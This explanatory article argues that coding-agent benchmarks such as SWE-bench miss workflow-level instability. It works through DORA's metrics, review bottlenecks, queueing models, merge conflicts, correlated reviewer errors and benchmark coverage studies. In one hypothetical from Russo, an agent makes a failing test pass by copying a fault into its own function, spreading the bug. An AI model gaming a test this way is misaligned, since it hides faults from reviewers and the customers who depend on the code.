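# Why task-level agent evaluations miss system-level instability in deployed workflows

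## What is a task-level evaluation, and what is instability in a workflow?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, for example to edit files or run programs. Most published comparisons of agents rely on task-level evaluation, in which a tester gives the agent separate tasks, scores each result on its own, and reports the share completed. In a system-level evaluation, a researcher measures how much work a whole team, workflow or organization finishes over a period of time, how much of that work people have to redo, how often something breaks, and how long the repair takes. A workflow is the set of linked steps, people and tools through which work passes from request to use.

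Software delivery has well-developed measures of both tasks and workflows. SWE-bench is a widely used task benchmark for coding agents. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade, supplies the best-known workflow measures. Both concern changes to a program that people use, so they can be compared by following a single change.

### From request to use

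Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that the checkout page rejects a valid postcode. Someone at the shop files the complaint as an issue, a ticket for a bug or a wanted feature. A developer or an agent finds the faulty code in the repository (the shared store of the program's files and their history), writes a fix on a separate copy, and saves it to the history as a commit. The developer or agent then opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before joining the main code.

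Automated tests now run on the proposal. They are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague also reviews the change for things the tests may not cover, such as whether the fix is in a sensible place and whether the next person will understand it. The reviewer may approve the change or send it back with comments, sometimes more than once. After approval, the developer merges the change into the main code, and the team deploys it by installing the new version in production, on the machines that serve real customers.

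Once released, the change is in operation. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes release as the moment "where the theoretical becomes practical—or not". If the new postcode check locks out every customer abroad, the shop has an incident, which is an unplanned interruption or degradation of a service in use. Someone must then roll back to the previous version or rush out a second fix.

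Organizations divide this path in different ways. *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, from the software vendor Develocity, divides the development lifecycle into eight stages, from intent to maintenance. Some companies require a manual security review before deployment, as in an example from DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). However the path is divided, a change finished at one stage is only the input to the next.

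### The part that SWE-bench scores

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from work that people had already completed. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each human fix, and dropped cases where no test went from failing to passing or that would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 that remained after software developers screened the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests.

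One of the 500 tasks comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. The issue is a report that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before a human fixed the bug. It looks for the fault and edits the files. Its edits become a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The benchmark's software, called the harness, applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs tests that the agent has never seen.

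These hidden tests fall into two groups. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it; in the sympy case, one such test checks that kernS now returns the right expression. The rest passed both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that repair one thing but break another. The median task has 51 tests in this second group. A task counts as resolved only if the harness can apply the patch and every test in both groups passes. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

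Before each new task, the software described by Jimenez and colleagues discards all changes from the last one and restores the repository to the new task's starting commit. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the current harness runs each task in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, to ensure "isolated evaluation for each task". *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it runs the benchmark, describes further precautions. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project history that came after the issue, so that the agent cannot look up the human solution.

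This setup makes sense for a test of skill, because each result is independent of the others and two agents face the same problem from the same starting point. It also means that neither the agent nor anyone else ever has to work on code the agent wrote the day before.

In the postcode fix example, SWE-bench covers only writing the fix and running the automated tests. The issue is supplied after somebody has decided that it deserves attention, and scoring stops before review, merge, deployment and operation. Passing the tests doesn't establish whether a maintainer would accept the patch, a question that METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined with four maintainers of the projects concerned. The benchmark also has other weaknesses. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the 500-task version in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer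 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and exposure to the solutions in training as the reasons. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, keeps the same basic procedure, in which a model must pass new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked.

### DORA's five measures

DORA's measurement begins at the commit and continues into operation. Its five measures fall into two groups, throughput and instability. Throughput is the amount of work that passes through the whole workflow in a given time. Instability is how often released changes fail or force unplanned repair work. The last column of the table uses the example of an invented team that makes 200 deployments in a month.

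| Measure | Group | Definition | Example month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Throughput | Time from a commit to its deployment in production | 1 day on average |
| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | 200 a month |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention | 2 hours on average |
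| Change fail rate | Instability | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or urgent fix | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Rework rate | Instability | Share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production | 16 of 200, or 8% |

Both instability rates are shares of all deployments, but they count different kinds. Of the team's 200 deployments, 10 (5%) went wrong and needed immediate intervention, and 16 (8%) were unplanned responses to incidents. In the online shop, the release that locked out foreign customers counts toward the first rate, and the urgent fix that followed counts toward the second. If the urgent fix also fails, it counts toward both. Adding the rates can therefore overstate the share of troubled deployments, which for this team is between 8% and 13%, depending on the overlap.

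The rework rate can exceed the change fail rate, as it does here, because one failure may take several attempts to repair and because an incident can come from an old fault rather than a recent deployment. *DORA 2025* (2025), by RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Google, describes a higher rework rate as normal.

Lead time starts at the commit, so it excludes the weeks the postcode complaint spent in a queue and the hours of writing before the first commit. It includes any review after the commit, but combines it with testing, merging and waiting for release in a single total. A team that wants to know how long its reviews take has to measure them separately, as DORA's lead, Harvey, suggests in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*. Harvey also advises teams to apply the five measures to one application or service at a time, because an average across systems as different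 as a mobile app and a mainframe would mean little.

Older accounts of DORA's work group the measures differently, and *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) traces the changes. From 2015 there were four measures, with time to recover and change fail rate grouped under stability. At that time, time to recover covered every kind of outage, including a power failure at a data centre. In 2023 DORA narrowed it to failures caused by a software change and gave it its present name. In 2024 DORA added the rework rate and moved recovery time to throughput.

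DORA made the move because change fail rate had never fitted well with the other three measures in the survey data. The move also makes some practical sense, since a team usually recovers by pushing another version through the same pipeline, and a quick pipeline makes recovery quick. An increase in "instability", as DORA now uses the word, therefore doesn't indicate how long repairs take. A "stability" figure from before 2024 combined change fail rate with recovery time.

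### Rates, counts and two kinds of rework

Both instability measures are rates, and a rate can improve while the number of failures grows. Suppose the team doubles its output to 400 deployments in the next month, and its change fail rate drops from 5% to 4%. Each deployment is now safer than before. The number of failed deployments has nevertheless risen from 10 to 16, because

failed deployments per month = deployments per month × change fail rate.

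If each recovery still takes two hours, total recovery time grows from 20 hours to 32. To keep the number of failures at ten, the team would have had to halve the failure rate to 2.5%. The number of failures rises whenever deployments grow by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

A developer about to release a change needs the rate, because it measures the risk of that release. For customers who cannot pay and the engineer who is called at night, the count is more useful because it reflects how often failures affect them.

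The rate also depends on how many changes a team puts in each deployment because, despite its name, change fail rate is the share of deployments that fail. Suppose each of the original 200 deployments contained one change, and ten of those changes were faulty. The rate would be 5%. If the team had bundled the same changes four to a deployment, it would have made only 50 deployments. If each faulty change was in a different deployment, ten of the 50 would have failed, a rate of 20%, even though the code and the number of failures were the same. A comparison of rates before and after a team adopts agents is therefore hard to interpret unless the size of its deployments is also known.

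"Rework" is also confusing, because people use the word for work done both before and after a release. Review rework is work a reviewer sends back for revision before release. It is a routine part of software development. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* observes that open-source issues and pull requests often took shape through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. DORA's rework rate covers only unplanned deployments that incidents force after release.

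Review rework and rework after release can each occur without the other. A pull request that goes through four rounds of comments and then runs without trouble adds nothing to DORA's rework rate, though it may well lengthen the lead time. If a tired reviewer approves a pull request in a minute and it brings down the checkout page that evening, there is no review rework, but there is a failed deployment and, most likely, an unplanned one to fix it. A stricter reviewer sends more work back and may let fewer faults through, so review rework can rise while rework after release falls. A claim that agents "increase rework" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says whether the rework happens before or after release.

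The benchmark score is the share of attempts that succeed, while DORA's change fail rate is the share of deployments that fail. An agent that resolves 80% of its tasks therefore does not necessarily have a change fail rate of 20%. Tests or review would stop many of its failed attempts before production, so those attempts would not be counted among the team's 200 deployments. If the team follows the path described above, all ten of its failed deployments came from changes that had passed the tests and satisfied a reviewer. A benchmark that scores only the tests could have counted those changes as successes.

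So we can't tell from a higher task score how many more changes will reach customers, how many of them will fail there, or how much time people will spend on checking and repair. Sometimes all of these will improve along with the score. The question is when a better task score fails to predict a better workflow, meaning one with more throughput and no more instability, or less instability and no less throughput. If throughput and instability both rise, whether the workflow is better also depends on how serious the failures are, since a broken checkout page does much more harm than a misaligned button.

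## How can each task go better while the workflow gets worse?

Even when an agent writes each fix faster and gets more of them right, the online shop's customers may wait longer for repairs or meet more failures. Six mechanisms can cause this. They involve the number of changes, the slowest step, the queue in front of it, conflicts between changes, errors that both writer and reviewer miss, and the state each change leaves the code in. Each mechanism follows from simple arithmetic, under assumptions that fit some teams better than others. The worked examples use invented figures unless a source is given.

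### More changes, more failures

A team can have more failures even as each release gets safer. For example, a better agent might take a team from 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate to 200 with a 4% rate. If each change is deployed separately, failures rise from five to eight a month.

Customers also receive 192 working changes instead of 95. Any trouble falls on the people who do the repairs. Suppose each failure takes a full day to repair, the month has 20 working days, and failures begin at random times. Any two failures then have just under a 10% chance of overlapping. Five failures form ten pairs, so the team can expect about one overlap a month. Eight failures form 28 pairs, so the team can expect nearly three. A team with one person on call might cope with one overlap a month but not with nearly three.

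None of this affects a benchmark score, because the tester decides how many tasks the agent attempts and nobody loses a day's work when a task fails.

The example assumes that the failure rate stays the same however many changes the team makes. Several of the other mechanisms give reasons to doubt that.

### The slowest step sets the pace

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the whole workflow's output. A team can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9 into the main code. Every change has to pass through all three steps, so the team finishes 4 a day.

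Now an agent doubles drafting from 4 changes a day to 8. Output rises only to 5, because the reviewers can handle no more. If the team also raises review capacity to 8, output rises to 8. Raising review capacity alone would have left output at 4, because only 4 changes a day would have reached the reviewers. Separate trials would therefore show a gain of one change a day from the agent and none from the extra reviewers, although the two together add four.

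Whether surplus drafts pile up depends on the team. If developers start only as many changes as the reviewers can take, some drafting capacity goes unused but no backlog forms. If they let the agent draft at full speed, eight changes enter review each day and five leave. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 working days for review. The team still completes more changes than before, 5 a day rather than 4, but a customer who reports a bug on day 20 waits far longer for the fix.

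This idea is part of Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, from operations management. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the theory to code review and concludes that faster code generation does not raise output while review remains the bottleneck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more patches, which makes review a likely bottleneck. But the bottleneck may be elsewhere. A 2026 article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes among the steps that have long limited delivery. A team held up at one of those steps would gain nothing from faster code generation or review.

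*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) distinguishes generation throughput, the rate at which candidate changes appear, from delivery throughput, the rate at which trustworthy changes reach users. SWE-bench does not account for limited reviewer time, so an agent's score is evidence only about generation throughput.

Wang's calculation treats all changes as alike and leaves out rework. Wang notes that anyone applying it to a real team would have to model rework, demand and varying quality separately.

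### Queues and returned work

Real queues form even when reviewers can handle more changes than arrive on average, although Wang's calculation shows none in that case. Changes arrive in bunches, some take much longer to review than others, and reviewers can't save free hours from a quiet day for a busy one.

Returned work adds to the load. Suppose *a* new changes enter review each day, and after each review the reviewer sends back a share *r*. The authors revise those changes and submit them again. The reviewer then faces *a* first attempts, *ar* second attempts, *ar*² third attempts and so on, which add up to

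reviews per day = *a* / (1 − *r*).

The simplest model in queueing theory, M/M/1, turns this into a waiting time. In the model, changes arrive at random moments, review times vary at random around an average, and a single reviewer takes the changes one at a time. If the reviewer can complete 10 reviews a day, the average time for one pass through review, including the wait, is

time per pass = 1 / (10 − *a*/(1 − *r*)) days.

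A change needs 1/(1 − *r*) passes on average, so its total time in review averages 1/(10(1 − *r*) − *a*) days. Mahmoud (2004) derives the general form of this result in a university lecture on computer system performance.

| New changes a day | Share sent back | Reviews a day | Time per pass | Total time in review | Changes in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 7.5 | 0.4 days | 0.5 days | 3 |
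| 7.2 | 20% | 9 | 1 day | 1.25 days | 9 |
| 7.2 | 25% | 9.6 | 2.5 days | 3.3 days | 24 |
| 7.2 | 28% | 10 | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With six new changes a day, a change spends a total of half a day in review. With 20% more changes, the total rises to 1.25 days, two and a half times as long. If the share sent back then rises from 20% to 25%, the total reaches 3.3 days. At 28%, the work would take up the reviewer's entire capacity of ten reviews a day. Slow days would then leave backlogs that the reviewer had no reliable spare time to clear, so the queue would grow without limit. If the share sent back stayed at 20%, the reviewer would reach full capacity at eight new changes a day.

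Better drafts may not prevent the delay. Suppose the agent that raised the number of new changes from 6 to 7.2 also improved them, so that the reviewer sent back 18% instead of 20%. The average change would be better, but it would still spend a full day in review instead of half a day.

The last column of the table follows from Little's law (*L* = *λW*). The average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. When 7.2 new changes arrive a day and each spends an average of 3.3 days in review, an average of 24 changes are in review at any time. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains why the law holds. While an item is in a queue, it adds to both the number of items present and the total waiting time, so both averages come from the same sum. The law therefore needs none of the M/M/1 assumptions,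 and it holds for any order of service and for arrivals that vary over the day.

A team can therefore use the law without a model of its queue. To estimate the average time pull requests stay open, it can divide the average number open by the average number that arrive each day. While a backlog is growing, the estimate is too low because it includes only the time that pull requests have waited so far.

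The M/M/1 figures are rougher. They leave out the time authors take to revise, and they assume that a change on its third attempt is as likely to come back as one on its first. A team with several reviewers would get different times, but the reviews required per day would still have to stay below the number the reviewers can complete. Queueing theorists have studied returned work for decades; Takács's *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963) dealt with a version from telephone traffic. LibreTexts' *Jackson Networks* covers more general models in which an item can go from any step to any other, so a change that a reviewer sends back can also load the test machines a second time.

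Uneven handling times also lengthen a queue, even when the average falls. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares tasks that people do by hand with tasks that AI drafts and people review. In its main example, a manual task takes about an hour, with little variation. An AI draft takes half an hour to review, but in 15% of cases an error escapes review and returns as extra work, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. Most tasks are now quick, but a few are very slow. The average wait depends on the squares of the handling times, so the slow tasks lengthen it disproportionately.

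If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Handling takes nine minutes less with AI, so the total is about 93 minutes either way. A manager who tracked handling time would see a 15% reduction, while the people waiting for the results would notice no difference. In a busier team, AI shortens the wait. With nine tasks every ten hours, the wait falls from almost five hours to just over three, because the lower average handling time moves the team away from overload. Bartolucci and Vivo find that the two waits are equal when about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

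Their model also offers a reason why a long queue might lower the quality of review. Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from a missed error will skip drafts that look safe enough, and will skip more of them as the queue grows. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and the chance of error below which the reviewer skips a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The reviewer now skips a draft with a one-in-four chance of error that they would have checked before. The model describes an ideal reviewer and is not based on observations of real ones. If real reviewers behave similarly, delay leads to instability because faults they would have caught reach production.

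On SWE-bench, a failed attempt lowers the score once. Nobody has to spend time on it later, and it doesn't delay other attempts.

### Changes that collide

Longer reviews also leave more changes open at once, and open changes can conflict with each other. Ten open changes form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, because *n* changes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of conflict, doubling the number of open changes from 10 to 20 more than quadruples the expected number of conflicts, from 0.45 to 1.9, even though no individual change is worse. In the review queue, where open changes went from 3 to 24, the number of pairs would go from 3 to 276.

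Many conflicts do customers no harm. If two changes edit the same lines, git, the tool most teams use to track versions, stops the merge until someone resolves the conflict. Git merges other conflicting changes without warning. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) gives an example of two changes that are each correct alone but break the program together: one makes a function require an extra input, and the other adds a call to the function in its old form.

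*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) measured conflicts of this sort at Uber before coding agents existed, counting changes that worked alone but broke the build or the tests when combined with the changes ahead of them. The chance of such a conflict was 5% with two open changes in the same part of the code and 40% with 16. That is somewhat lower than the roughly 54% expected if the sixteenth change had faced a separate 5% risk from each of the other 15. Before one launch of Uber's app for riders, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, each of which had passed its tests. Together the changes made the app perform much worse, and engineers spent several hours searching for the cause.

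Agents often work side by side in this way. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 public repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request. They tried to merge a sample of these overlapping pairs, one from each repository. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and in 41.7% of pairs from different products, although mixed pairs made up 0.5% of the total. The study shows that agents' changes often conflict, but it has no comparison group of human pull requests, so people's changes might conflict just as often under the same conditions.

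A fault can also spread from one open change to another. In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) imagines a billing program in which one change wrongly drops the last day of every billing period. Meanwhile, another agent is adding a function that calculates a period's length. When that agent updates its copy of the code, a test fails because the two functions disagree, and the agent makes the test pass by dropping the last day in its own function too. Reversing the original change then no longer repairs the program, because the second function still drops the day.

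How far such a fault spreads depends on how many other changes each faulty change passes it to. If the average is 0.5, the expected total is two faulty changes, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and above 1 the spread can sustain itself. Russo used records of 33,105 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 to calculate how often faults would have to cross between changes that share a file for the spread to sustain itself. In 13 repositories, which contained 42.5% of the pull requests, one crossing in 20 opportunities would be enough under the model.

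Russo identified places where faults could spread but did not measure whether, or how often, they did. In the most crowded repository, 96% of the overlap involved documentation and the files that control automated testing, where faults may spread less often than in code.

A reviewer who reads one change at a time will miss most of these problems, and so will a benchmark such as SWE-bench, which tests each patch separately.

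### Checks that share a blind spot

If human reviewers are the bottleneck, one remedy is to let agents review as well. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review will limit delivery and become a formality under time pressure, while agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. Whether the remedy works depends partly on which errors the reviewing agent misses.

Suppose a writer makes an error in 10% of changes and a reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any error, 2% of changes pass review with an error. Now suppose the reviewer always misses a particular half of the writer's errors, perhaps because both misread requirements in the same way. Those errors get through in 5% of changes. The reviewer also misses 20% of the remaining errors, which affects another 1% of changes. In total, 6% of changes pass review with an error, three times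 as many as before.

A better writer may not make up for this. Say the team switches to an agent that errs on only 7% of changes, and also uses it to replace the independent reviewer. Half of its errors escape automatically (3.5% of changes), and so do a fifth of the rest (0.7%), so 4.2% of changes pass review with an error. That is more than twice as many as before, even though the agent makes fewer errors than the old writer did.

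*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) states the general rule that if two checkers tend to make the same errors, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that one does, rather than the product of the two chances. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models do tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. It mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which is a different task from reviewing code. The finding is still a reason for caution, because a team is likely to pick accurate models for both jobs.

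Models can nevertheless catch many of their own errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of code with proven security flaws, each to the model that had written it, and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21.3%, which is close to the 20% in the example. But the researchers had told the models what kind of problem to look for, and every piece of code had one, so an ordinary review would probably be harder.

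A reviewer from another developer might miss fewer of the writer's errors, but the benefit is hard to isolate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a comparison of a model's review of its own work with reviews of that work by three models from two other developers. The outside models also differ from the writer in ability, so a difference in the results could come from their independence or their skill.

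Agents that see each other's judgments may also copy them. Wang modelled one agent that proposes an answer and three that review it, each right 90% of the time when judging alone. Without copying, the three reviewers unanimously approved 10.1% of the wrong proposals. When each reviewer had an 80% chance of copying the proposer, they unanimously approved 59.6%. Copying raised the error rate of the majority decision from 3.5% to 9.6%, but the rate stayed at 3.5% when reviewers had to commit to a judgment before seeing anyone else's.

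Hiding earlier judgments helps against copying but not against shared errors, and a team may be unable to tell from its records whether it needs that precaution. Wang shows that, with one writer and one reviewer, copying and shared errors can produce exactly the same pattern of votes.

SWE-bench checks an agent's work with hidden tests that come from a human fix, so the checker is independent of the agent. The score doesn't measure how many of the agent's errors a reviewer in a real workflow would catch, or whether a second agent would catch any that the first missed.

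### Work left for the next change

In a deployed workflow, unlike on SWE-bench, every change stays, and the next developer or agent has to build on it. In the online shop, an agent might fix the checkout by writing a new postcode check instead of correcting the one it shares with the account page. Another agent might later write a third check for the delivery page. The tests pass after each change. But when the postal service introduces a new kind of postcode, somebody has to find and update all three checks, and any they miss will cause another bug.

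Suppose an agent cuts the work on a change from four hours to two, but each change makes the next one take 0.5% more work. After 139 changes, the work per change is back to four hours. A team that makes ten changes a day reaches that point in 14 working days. If each change added only 0.05%, it would take almost 1,400 changes. How soon the time saving disappears depends heavily on this rate, which few teams would know.

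The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the old way of working left the code no harder to change and that nobody tidies up. Lehman observed, in the laws of software evolution that Russo cites, that a program in use becomes more complex unless people work to prevent it, and this was true long before agents. Agents make matters worse only if they add complexity faster than the team and its tools remove it. They could do so just by making more changes, even if each change is as tidy as a person's.

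The O'Reilly article describes code from AI as more likely than human code to be "locally correct but architecturally inconsistent". AI code may pass its own tests and still violate assumptions the surrounding code depends on. The article doesn't measure that difference. Russo describes a related way problems build up, where a new change inherits a mistaken assumption from a faulty change that has already merged. This can happen even if the two changes are never open at the same time, so a team that limits parallel work is still at risk.

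### When a higher volume is safer

A team can also make more changes and spend less time on repairs. If better tests reduce the failure rate to 2%, 200 changes produce four failures, down from five with 100 changes. If the rate stays at 4% but each repair takes half a day instead of a full day, the eight failures take four days to repair, while the original five took five days.

Changes spend less time in review if capacity grows in proportion to volume. When the number of new changes rose from 6 to 7.2 a day, their time in review rose from half a day to 1.25 days. If the reviewer could also complete 12 reviews a day instead of 10, perhaps because automated checks had already dealt with the simple problems, the time would be 0.42 days, less than at the start. Volume and capacity would each have grown by 20%, so the spare capacity that keeps waits short would also have grown by 20%.

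Agents can help a team catch up when it has more work than it can handle. Suppose 11 tasks arrive every ten hours and each takes an hour by hand, so the backlog grows without end. With the figures from Bartolucci and Vivo's example, where a task takes 0.85 hours of human time with AI, the team can keep up if it uses AI for more than 61% of its tasks. This works only if review and expected rework together take less human time than the manual task, however quickly the agent produces a draft. The total must include rework done by other teams or customers, or the organization may only have moved the work elsewhere.

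Splitting work into smaller changes can reduce conflicts if the smaller changes also get through review faster. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that small agent pull requests were significantly less likely to conflict with the main code than larger ones, but splitting also creates more of them. Suppose a team splits ten open changes into 20, each touching half as many files. The number of pairs rises from 45 to 190, but if the files are chosen at random, two of the smaller changes are only about a quarter as likely to share one, so the expected number of conflicts barely changes. If each change is also open for half as long, the average number of open changes returns to ten by Little's law, and the expected number of conflicts falls to about a quarter of the original.

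A team can also test open changes together before merging them, though this catches only the conflicts that its tests can detect. At 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of checks each, testing them one at a time at Uber would have made the last change wait more than 20 days. Preparing for every combination of passes and failures would have taken seven test runs for three changes and 1,023 for ten. Uber's SubmitQueue system instead estimates which changes will pass, tests the most likely combinations in parallel, and handles unrelated changes separately. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the system kept the main code working with thousands of changes a day. Uber later reported in an engineering post that improvements to the system cut the computing resources for these checks by 53% and waits by 37%.

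The O'Reilly article recommends catching faults that pass every test by releasing a change to 1% of users, watching the results, and rolling back quickly if something goes wrong. If a new postcode check locked out every customer abroad, the shop would probably notice while only 1% of users had the change. A fault that affects one customer in 10,000 is much harder to catch. In a shop with 50,000 customers a day, 500 would use the new version on the first day, with about a 5% chance that any of them would encounter the fault.

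## What do agent benchmarks score, and what do they leave out?

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and consists mostly of small bug fixes, so its omissions might not be typical. Researchers have since released hundreds of other benchmarks, some covering whole projects or live services. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks for the conditions people face when they work in an organization. For 404 of them (77%), it found no claim that the tasks, environment or grading included any such condition.

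### Two kinds of difficulty

They define technical difficulty as how hard a task is for someone who already has a clear goal, the necessary information and permission to act. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to get those things from other people or systems. Their example is an employee who must work out the official service dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the employee may need facts from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former staff. Some of the sources conflict, some of the information is confidential, and a deadline is close.

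An engineering problem with a complete specification may be very hard without requiring anyone else's help. SWE-bench tasks involve little organizational difficulty, because the agent starts with the issue, the code and permission to edit it. The online shop's postcode fix would become organizationally difficult if the delivery team kept the list of valid postcodes, the finance team had to approve each new country, and the two teams disagreed.

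Barres and colleagues describe these conditions along six dimensions. The table gives the number of benchmarks whose developers claim to include each one.

| Dimension | What it covers | Benchmarks (of 522) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the task and other people's activities depend on each other | 19 (4%) | A human collaborator or a simulated user (6 each) |
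| Information structure | Who holds the necessary knowledge, and whether sources agree | 66 (13%) | Conflicting sources (25) |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | 27 (5%) | A written policy or set of rules (11) |
| Temporal structure | When, and in what order, things must happen | 34 (7%) | An order set by a process (13) |
| Incentive structure | Whether the people involved want the same outcome, and what they stand to gain or lose | 44 (8%) | An adversary or attacker (12) |
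| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change while the work is under way | 45 (9%) | A world or system that changes on its own (27) |

The sample combines benchmarks from two public indices, benchmark papers that six AI conferences selected for a talk or an award, and benchmarks that at least two of five leading AI companies reported. Most of the developers know about organizational conditions, since 60% of the papers mention at least one dimension. Only 23% (118 benchmarks) claim to include one, and 16% report a separate result for one.

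Even the 118 benchmarks rarely resemble an office. About half include just one dimension, and only four require knowledge that colleagues hold. Coverage grew from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026, partly because the indices have recently included a larger share of agent benchmarks. When Barres and colleagues selected 523 papers about organizations or games, 77% claimed at least one dimension. Benchmarks with organizational content therefore exist, but few become prominent.

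The 23% figure is based on labels assigned by a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the paper describing each benchmark, or a web page or similar document where the researchers found no paper. Every positive label needed a word-for-word quotation, and the researchers removed labels whose quotations did not appear in the text. This protects against invented evidence, but the model did not see the tasks themselves, which may contain conditions that their developers never wrote about, so the true share could be higher.

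As a check, the researchers labelled 40 benchmarks twice, and 94% of the labels matched. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because nearly all the labels are "no". Only 235 of 3,132 possible labels in the full sample (7.5%) are positive, and two coders assigning positives at random at that rate would agree about 86% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with human coders. The broad finding that these conditions are rare probably still holds, since the model would have had to miss a great many of them for it to be wrong. The differences between dimensions, such as 7% and 9%, are too small to rely on.

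Two of the study's four authors, including Barres, work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations and could gain from demand for new benchmarks of this kind. Barres also discloses having led the work on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the study presents as a good example. In that benchmark, the success rate dropped by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a user through some of the steps instead of doing everything itself. These are old models, but the result suggests that organizational conditions can change scores considerably.

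The six dimensions describe what the agent has to cope with but leave out how its work affects everyone else. A benchmark could include all six without measuring throughput or instability. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach the right answer in a way that delays other people or gives them unnecessary work. Several recent benchmarks capture some of those effects by scoring a larger unit than a single patch.

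### Changes that a maintainer would merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench's test results with the judgments of four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

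The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

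Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Such defects may never cause an incident, but they can make the next change harder.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Newer models may do better, since the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

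Revision still takes reviewers' time. If reviewers sent back half of all submissions instead of a fifth, each finished change would need an average of two reviews instead of 1.25. Two agents with the same test score could therefore create very different amounts of work for reviewers.

FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition updated to version 2.0 in October 2026, scores code partly on whether it meets maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark of whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task is a real issue from an open-source project. The grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and the project's conventions.

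A checklist like this lets Cognition apply maintainers' standards to thousands of patches without consulting the maintainers again, but it cannot reproduce the judgment of a maintainer who has already reviewed 20 changes that day.

### Whole requests in company code

SWE-bench changes are small, at around 15 lines in one file. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE-Bench, a benchmark of larger changes, with a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and the e-commerce company Alibaba, took its 43 tasks from internal development records. The agent receives the existing code and a product requirements document, which sets out what a change must do and which business rules and technical limits apply.

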